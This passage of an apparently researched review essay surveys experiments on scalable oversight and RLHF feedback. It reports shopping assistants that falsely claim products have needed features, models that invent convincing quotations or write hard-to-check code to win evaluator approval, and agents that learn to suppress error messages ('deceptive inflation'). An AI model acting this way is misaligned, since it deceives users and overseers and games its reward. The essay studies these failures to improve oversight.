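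Asghari and colleagues, on the other hand, got better results by selecting which answers to compare than by using random pairs with the same frequent updating. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimated how likely the judge was to prefer one answer to another. For every prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the judge compared the two for which these estimates varied most.

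The difference may come from which pairs each method selects. Oh and colleagues' method favoured pairs that the model already rated very differently, so the judge's choice may often have been predictable. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs whose outcome the reward model could not predict. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes a Google project that likewise sent experts only borderline cases, although more accurate labels may explain part of the reduction in training data.

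All these experiments measured average performance on fairly uniform tasks, where a random sample is representative. They provide little evidence about rare but serious faults, which random samples usually miss. Even a crude method of flagging suspicious actions could help find such faults, provided it flags the right ones.

### Many cheap judgments or a few expensive ones

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris treats oversight as a question of how much careful review a developer can afford. Shlegeris expects researchers to be able to label a few cases themselves, slowly and at great expense. Similarly, researchers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but not fast enough to test every new version of a model thoroughly.

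On this view, much depends on how many labels a powerful model needs. With 500 hours in total, experts can spend three minutes on each label if the model needs 10,000, but five hours on each if it needs only 100, which may be enough to find a well-hidden security hole.

One reader of the essay questioned whether people can judge an action on its own. For example, a left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. A reply suggested judging a maze-solver by where it ends up, and a code change by the full record of how the system produced it. That seems right, but each judgment then takes more work.

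Shlegeris asked for research on the trade-off between label quality and quantity, which Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, to answer yes-or-no questions about science, common sense and short passages of text. Accurate labels cost a notional $1 each, and rough labels from a much smaller model cost $0.10 each.

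Buying only rough labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying mostly or only accurate ones worked best with about $1,000 or more. In between, training on many rough labels first and then on some accurate ones worked best. With $257, for example, this gave 77% accuracy when nine-tenths of the labels were rough. Rough labels teach a model the task cheaply, but additional ones eventually add little, and accurate labels are needed to correct the remaining mistakes.

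Larger models needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 accurate labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but that number was not always enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this result weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the test unusually easy. Still, it fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of very capable models might do best with a few expensive labels.

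The larger models could already answer most of these questions, so the labels only had to bring that knowledge out. The rough labels were also right more than half the time, so the experiment does not show what happens when hurried reviewers share the same mistake.

### When a model stands in for the expert

Most of these experiments used a model as the judge, which let researchers collect hundreds of thousands of judgments cheaply and measure exactly how far a policy had drifted from the judge's standard. But it also made the model's judgments correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

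Full recovery in Ye and Benton's story experiment means that Claude Opus 4.1 rated the stories as highly as if it had judged every one during training. Its instructions were to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. The result does not establish whether human readers would prefer the new stories. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs too similar to one another, and Ye and Benton had to stop that training early by hand.

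A model may also be easier to imitate than a person. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the same company and probably judge research plans in similar ways. This could help explain why Haiku recovered 39% of the gap with no expert feedback in its instructions. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but they did not shift because of fatigue or rising expectations as the stories improved, the way human trainers' scores often do.

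Asghari and colleagues used a more realistic judge, which had learned from human choices. But it gave each answer a fixed score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into choices, so it could not reproduce the circular preferences that Xing found in people's votes on chatbots. A method that works well with this judge may therefore need more data when people make the choices.

The value of written reasons from human experts is especially uncertain. Opus wrote each critique before scoring and was told to base the score on it, so the critique probably contained most of what determined the score. A human expert may know at once that a story is weak but struggle to say why, and a reward model that learns from incomplete reasons will miss whatever the expert left out.

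Opus 4.5 graded the research plans by reading them, and nobody ran the experiments. A persuasive plan that would have failed could therefore score as highly as one that would have worked, and the policy would learn to write both kinds. A human expert who graded the plans only by reading them would have the same limitation.

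## Experiments that compare judging before and after the outcome

An evaluator who grades a research plan before anyone runs the experiment is predicting how the experiment will go. Much everyday feedback on AI systems is also a prediction. When a shopper gives a chatbot five stars after a conversation about televisions, but before the television arrives, the rating reflects how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out. Much of what the shopper knows about the television came from the chatbot.

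The chatbot can therefore earn five stars by giving good advice or by making the shopper too optimistic, and training on the ratings will reinforce whichever works. Training on user ratings may have contributed in this way to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Controlled experiments give clearer evidence about the cause, because researchers can train one copy of a model on judgments made before the outcome and another on judgments made after it.

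### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, consider a person who talks to an AI adviser until step k and then acts for N more steps. The hindsight value is the total reward the person actually receives after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t r_t, summed from t = k to t = k + N

r_t is how good step t is by the person's own preferences. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The foresight value is the total that the person expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends.

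Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to a shopper, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain set has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the shopper would rather buy nothing. The chatbot then claims that the set has 8K, which makes the shopper 95% sure. The foresight value rises to 0.9, and the shopper buys the set. If it turns out to have only 4K, the hindsight value is −1, so the false claim left the shopper worse off than if they had bought nothing.

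Once the shopper has seen the picture, the chatbot's claim can no longer change their estimate of the screen's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can offer the same protection. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator gives feedback after seeing an outcome generated by a world model, which predicts how events will unfold. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input, so that the chatbot's claims affect the person's decision but not the prediction of how it turns out.

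### How much of the outcome an evaluator needs to see

Evaluators can rarely follow an outcome to its end. Liang and colleagues therefore proved a limit on how much the unseen part can matter. If an evaluator compares two outcomes after seeing N steps of each, the remaining steps can change the difference in their values by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. Each extra step multiplies this limit by γ, so it shrinks exponentially.

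For example, if γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the total discounted reward over an unlimited future is at most 10. The rewards an evaluator hasn't seen can change the comparison between two outcomes by up to 1.1 after 20 steps, but by only 0.05 after 50. Suppose outcome A is better than outcome B by 1, so that under the usual logistic formula an evaluator with full information would choose A 73% of the time. An evaluator who has seen 20 steps might choose A anywhere from 48% to 89% of the time, while one who has seen 50 steps would choose it 72% to 74% of the time.

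The theorem assumes that evaluators correctly value whatever they have seen. It also depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99, the part still unseen after 50 steps can hold 60% of the total possible value. For a person who cares about next year as much as about today, γ is 1 and the theorem gives no limit.

### Training a shopping assistant both ways

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the evaluator. The customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but could only find out whether a product had it by asking the assistant. In some scenarios the assistant did not have this information either.

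The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two stores, could buy one of three products or nothing, and then chose the store with the better service. With immediate feedback, it chose straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it first learned some of the outcome, such as whether its purchase had the required feature. With full or "oracle" hindsight, it first received all the information about the outcome. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and used 10,000 of them for training.

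They trained the assistants with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves. They then measured how much the advice had actually helped:

| What the customer does | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product with the feature, when price is not a priority | 1 |
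| Buys a product with the feature, when price is a priority | cheapest suitable price ÷ price paid |

In one scenario, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but the store's three sets, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, all had 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the two cheaper sets had 8K, and the customer bought the one for $1,021. A customer who believed this might well rate the conversation 5 out of 5, but the purchase had a utility of −1. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three had 8K, so the customer bought nothing and had a utility of 0.

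The first version of *RLHS* gives the following average results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
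| DPO, full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, and that customers on average would have been better off not visiting the store.

A larger reward model delayed over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even a reward model that predicted the evaluator's choices perfectly would not help the shopping assistant. It would still reward false claims, because the evaluator preferred the store that made them. The timing of the feedback matters more than the training method. When Liang and colleagues tried a third method, SimPO, utility was −0.49 with immediate feedback and 0.16 with partial hindsight.

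Most of the benefit came from the first piece of information about the outcome. With PPO, partial hindsight raised utility by 0.89, and full hindsight added only another 0.06. But partial hindsight still allows subtler misleading advice. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The store had suitable models for $950 and $770, and a $584 model with no information about its racks in the product data. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable. If the $584 model was unsuitable, this purchase has a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, and the customer could notice the loss only by learning about the other dishwashers.

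### What the assistant could still report

Immediate feedback could have made the assistant worse at identifying which products had the feature, or less inclined to report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up on the same shopping task. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, they made three versions of the assistant's private information, which listed the product as having the required feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for the feature. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed.

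| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B. After training on immediate satisfaction, it claimed that the product had the feature in most cases, whatever its information.

The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probability of each answer to measure what the model believed. Training changed these probabilities much less than it changed the claims to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had become confused about it.

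The assistant had the relevant facts and usually reported them before RLHF, so the feedback discouraged good behaviour it already showed. Just 10,000 comparisons produced this effect, so learning from few judgments doesn't help if those judgments reward the wrong thing.

### Human customers

The training used no human feedback, so the results depend on whether Llama-3.1-70B reacts as people do. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios from the training set, each with 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched those of participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show near-perfect agreement, because a model that matched the majority 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about 5% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out disagreement among the participants.

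In the main study, 200 people shopped with versions of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. The researchers told each person which feature they needed. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and received replies the models had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

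| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a company that compared them by ratings at the end of the conversation would have found no reason to prefer the honest one. People who gave higher first ratings to the assistant trained with hindsight also tended to have higher utility. The researchers found no significant relationship between first ratings and utility for the other assistant.

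The second rating was a reaction to being told about an outcome, since the participants did not spend their own money or live with a television they disliked. The study also covered only ten scenarios. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80% of them, while the one trained with hindsight made none. More participants would make the ratings more precise, but estimating how often such claims occur would require more scenarios.

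### Effects on other questions

A model that learns to mislead shoppers might also become less truthful elsewhere. Liang and colleagues tested their assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models. They used a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question. Training on shopping conversations with immediate feedback made the models less accurate, while training with partial hindsight made them more accurate. This held for both models and both training methods.

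In the 2026 version of *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues report that models trained with hindsight also did better than the alternatives on two other benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM. This suggests that feedback on a narrow task can make a model more or less truthful in general. The lower accuracy on TruthfulQA is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that the models' multiple-choice answers about products changed much less than their claims. One possible explanation is that TruthfulQA's false answers are unusually tempting, so a weaker tendency to tell the truth also affects which of two answers a model chooses.

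### When the simulator is wrong

Outcomes were easy to simulate in the shopping task because the researchers had a table of every product's features. In the first version of the paper, they describe giving the simulated customer "ground truth information" about the purchase. No such table exists for most real advice, so a world model has to predict the results of a diet or a change of career rather than look them up.

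Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model can still be useful. Its errors do not depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them. This is an advantage over human foresight, but the errors can still cause harm. Suppose treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 50%, but the world model predicts that B helps 70%. An assistant trained on the simulated outcomes will learn to recommend B, because patients who take B do better in the simulation, and it can do so without saying anything false.

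The argument also depends on leaving the assistant's output out of the simulation. This is possible for a television because its resolution is the same whatever the assistant says. But if an AI system writes software, the world model can't predict what the software will do without reading it. The system could then learn to write code that the world model wrongly predicts is safe, just as the shopping assistant learned to make claims that sounded good to the customer.

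The researchers expect hindsight simulation to improve as AI systems become more capable, because better world models will make more accurate predictions. They add that these models need not be aligned with human values. That claim seems reasonable for a model that has learned only to predict, as long as developers can check its predictions against real events. The claim is harder to rely on if the model might slant its predictions and the outcomes are years away.

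### When the outcome takes time

Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors but delays feedback. If a television takes two days to arrive, the delay is at least two days instead of a few minutes. The √(kT) bound suggests that this delay is tolerable. Over a year, increasing the delay from one day to two raises the lost share from 5.2% to 7.4%, ignoring constants. Quick feedback does not help if evaluators consistently prefer false reassurance, so waiting is probably worthwhile for outcomes that arrive within days.

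Real outcomes also involve luck. Suppose good advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time. If evaluators compare one case of each by result alone, half the comparisons are ties, and the good advice wins 60% of the rest. By the earlier formula, identifying the better adviser with 99% confidence takes about 230 decisive comparisons, or 460 in total. Evaluators who also consider what the adviser could have known may need fewer, but they are then partly judging the conversation again, and a persuasive adviser may influence them.

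Some harms appear later than evaluators can practically wait. A loan may make a borrower better off for the first month and much worse off over the next three years. Evaluators who give feedback after a month will either overlook the repayments or have to predict how hard the borrower will find them. An adviser trained on this feedback could learn to recommend choices that look beneficial when judged but cause harm later. The theorem on partial outcomes is of little help here, because it limits the effect of the unseen part only to the extent that people discount the future.

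### Asking the same people again later

Developers could also ask users to judge an AI system's answer again after acting on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect such judgments. A language model sorts the user's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into topics such as travel, shopping and homework. If a conversation falls under one of nine topics, the extension asks the user to rate it for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust.

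BITE then checks the user's Gmail account for a related email, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. If the email has the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the user the old exchange and asks for new ratings. It also asks whether the user will share their browsing history from the time in between. That history stays on the user's computer until they agree.

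Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were unfavourable to the AI systems, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed. The direction of the changes is suggestive, but eight people are too few to estimate how large the changes were.

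The interviews suggest why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. But the repeated questions made one participant more aware of how often chatbots agree with their users, which led that person to take the chatbots' praise less seriously. The extension may therefore have changed the judgments it was meant to record.

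Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure whether the advice worked. They acknowledge that lower ratings could reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after it has happened. A related email does not show that the user followed the advice, either. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and the user might not learn the result until a grade arrived weeks later, if at all.

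Neither project tested whether a model gives better advice when it is trained on people's later judgments of real outcomes. BITE did not train a model, and the RLHS assistants learned only from a simulated customer's judgments. A large developer could afford to run this test. BITE's participants each provided about nine pairs of ratings in two weeks, so collecting 10,000 pairs would take about 1,100 people. At the study's rates of $40 to $100 each, this would cost roughly $45,000 to $113,000. Collecting 10,000 pairs about shopping alone would take nearly 12,000 people, because just under 10% of the conversations were about shopping.

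## Experiments with evaluators who lack time, information or skill

Evaluators can make many judgments correctly without waiting for an outcome. The answer to a question about a short story is in the story, and anyone who runs a program on enough inputs will find out whether it works. But most evaluators have only minutes to read or test. Some also see only part of what the system did, or don't know enough to understand it.

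### A few minutes per answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people under time pressure could judge a model's work before and after RLHF. It used two tasks with known correct answers, so evaluators' mistakes could be identified.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for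 correct judgments, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced the work.

Wen and colleagues did not train their models on these people's judgments. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model fitted to earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the task's two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

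| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but its accuracy hardly improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's summary writes these figures as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to approve a wrong answer. The researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

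An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, although the researchers counted unsure evaluators as disagreeing with the model. If a developer trained the next reward model on such judgments, collecting more of them would not help, because consistent mistakes do not average out.

The evaluators worked just as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540). But the models' mistakes had become harder to see. The reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from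 the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set for the same problem, but failed the evaluator's first test.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers. These models became more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

### Flaws in the training setup

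Wen and colleagues presented their procedure as a standard form of RLHF. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They inspected the code for the reading task and found that neither reward model received the passage, so the models could score how good an argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

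The policy received little of the passage either, because the software cut it off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the right answer, and almost nine in ten did not. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it cannot learn to answer correctly more often.

They then reran the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. Chandna and colleagues next gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer policy model that could read longer texts. They also told the policy model to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

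When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the scores rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing passages. The team did not have the computing budget to find out whether the model or the instructions were responsible.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information to represent people who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They said they had not instructed any model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and noted that popular training software often shortens inputs. But the paper never discusses the decision to limit the information, although an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. The people whose judgments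 trained that reward model also worked without the passage, but they had software that identified which quotations were genuine.

The critique seems right about what the reading-task experiment can support. The experiment shows that a model trained on a reward that cannot detect falsehoods may learn to write falsehoods that also convince real people, who were not part of the training. It does not show how often this happens when both that model and the reward model have the information they need.

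Other findings are less affected. Evaluators approved 30% to 47% of wrong answers even before RLHF, so a few minutes' judgment can be unreliable regardless of later training. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. This may have encouraged dense code, though they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected reading model's remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of the total, were harder to spot.

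The shopping assistant trained on immediate satisfaction made false claims even though it had the relevant product information, so the problem can occur without any information missing from the policy's input.

### Seeing only part of what happened

When a system works faster than people can read, its evaluators usually see a summary or a log and guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a system learns from RLHF in this situation. They assumed that evaluators know what they want and judge sensibly based on what they believe happened.

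In one of their examples, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a program that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. A log that stops after the drivers could therefore mean that the agent never tried to install CUDA, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely:

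| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | What the log shows | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Agent stopped | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors gets an average score of 3.5, and the evaluator also estimates 3.5. An agent that hides its errors averages only 3.0, but the evaluator estimates 4.5. RLHF will therefore teach the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation".

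A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this only if they were at least 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. If they were less sure, an empty log would still look better to them than an error message.

An evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure, they value stopping at −4.4. They correctly value trying openly at −2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to try openly. The agent gives up 3.5 units of real value to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on a detailed account of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

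These two failures cover every case in which RLHF passes over the best policy for a worse one that looks better. For the worse policy to look better, evaluators must overrate it more than the best policy, or underrate it less. The proof assumes that the same situation always produces the same log. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so a larger feedback budget would not help.

An evaluator's misjudgments would cancel out on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic, and they are especially unlikely to hold during training, when the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

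They also tried to correct for the missing information by building the evaluator's beliefs into the training method. They tested this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The corrected method chose the right policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore revealed only the average value of those two outcomes, and many different reward functions fitted the choices equally well.

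The correction also requires knowing how likely each evaluator considers each explanation of each log, and nobody knows this for real people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in estimating these probabilities do little harm when the evaluators' choices are otherwise informative enough. They also mention a simpler option, which is to give evaluators the full record in some cases and only the log in the rest. This makes the feedback more accurate but covers fewer cases.

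### Testing help for non-experts

An evaluator who doesn't understand the work needs more than extra time and a complete log to judge it. Researchers have proposed several ways to help such evaluators, but it is hard to tell whether they work if nobody can check the result.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, and experts check the results at the end. If the non-experts do nearly as well as experts would have, their method might also work on tasks for which no experts exist.

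Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes. Answer keys took the place of the experts.

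| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Non-experts with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, individual participants closed a little over half of the gap between non-experts and experts. They learned to distrust the model's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to repeat a question in a new conversation to see whether the answer changed.

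The model's help raised participants' accuracy but did not save time. On the exam questions, their conversations averaged about 11 turns per answer. The help also made them overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question showed the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

The experiment was small, with four participants and 100 questions for each task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well without help, since the design requires people who need it. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which evaluators of a new kind of work would not have. They did not train the model on the participants' answers, so the experiment measured the quality of the labels, not what a model would learn from them.

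More recent work divides the cases between people and a model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a model was more accurate than human raters, even assisted ones, when it was confident, but less accurate when it was unsure. A developer can therefore accept the model's confident ratings and send the rest to people. This saves raters' time. The study's experiments with human raters took an average of 185 hours each for at most 611 examples, or at least 18 minutes per example.

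Dividing the work this way means relying on the model's confidence. That confidence was a good guide in this experiment, but if a model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, no person will review those cases, and wrong labels may enter the training data.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that each debater has an incentive to find flaws in the other's argument, so the judge only has to understand the flaws that the debaters point out.

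Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with 1,024 steps is correct. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. If the debaters play well, that one check settles the whole claim. In theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could use this method to decide questions far too complex to answer alone.

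Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with longer arguments, stronger models and software that verified quotations. Human judges who could not see the passage were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for judges without help.

Part of the benefit in such tests comes from the quotations, which give judges evidence they would otherwise lack. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had a smaller advantage when researchers later tested it on mathematics, coding and logic. They measured this advantage against "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But some of these experiments assigned the adviser an answer it would not have chosen, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be in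 practice and exaggerates debate's advantage.

The 2026 study is closer to training. It tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge decide what reward a model's answer deserves, and found that debate does help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate led human judges to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI judges. If this result is general, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people. But debate would also require more human time, because developers could not hand the judging to a weaker model.

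Choosing the right answer after a debate is also different from teaching a model to give right answers. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory assumed the debaters already knew how the judge decides. In their own model, the debaters must learn this from the verdicts, one question at a time, without ever being told the true answers.

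In this setting, wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm. With ordinary labels, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about the share of wrong labels, provided the problem is learnable. Lechner and colleagues prove that with debate, on some problems, a learner makes only d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of dk if k verdicts are wrong. For example, if d is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, about 10% of the learner's answers could be wrong, ignoring constant factors. This is a worst case, and nobody has measured whether real debates behave this way. But it suggests that developers should not assume a few wrong verdicts will have little effect.

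They also found problems on which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn from the verdict, not only to win. But the theory assumes that both debaters are trying to find the truth, and people originally made debaters compete because they could not count on this.

Debate can save the judge time if it directs attention to the point that matters, and it can make judgments more accurate. But the judge then relies partly on the opposing debater to point out flaws. If both debaters overlook a flaw, or if neither can explain it in terms the judge understands, the judge will probably miss it.

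### Breaking a task into parts

An evaluator who cannot judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers could judge each step without reading the book. Only about 5% of the resulting summaries were as good as human-written ones.

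*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who ask an AI system to build a website. They often can't judge the finished code, and may not know how to describe what they want. The researchers' system therefore asks for their judgments at the beginning. It divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about each one. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes a detailed specification.

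To test this by sandwiching, Zhou and colleagues described 37 real websites in documents that represented what a user wanted. A language model played the user. It could read the document but started with only a vague request, such as asking for a recipe-sharing site. Another model scored the final specification by the share of the document's requirements it met.

| Model writing the specification | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
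|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

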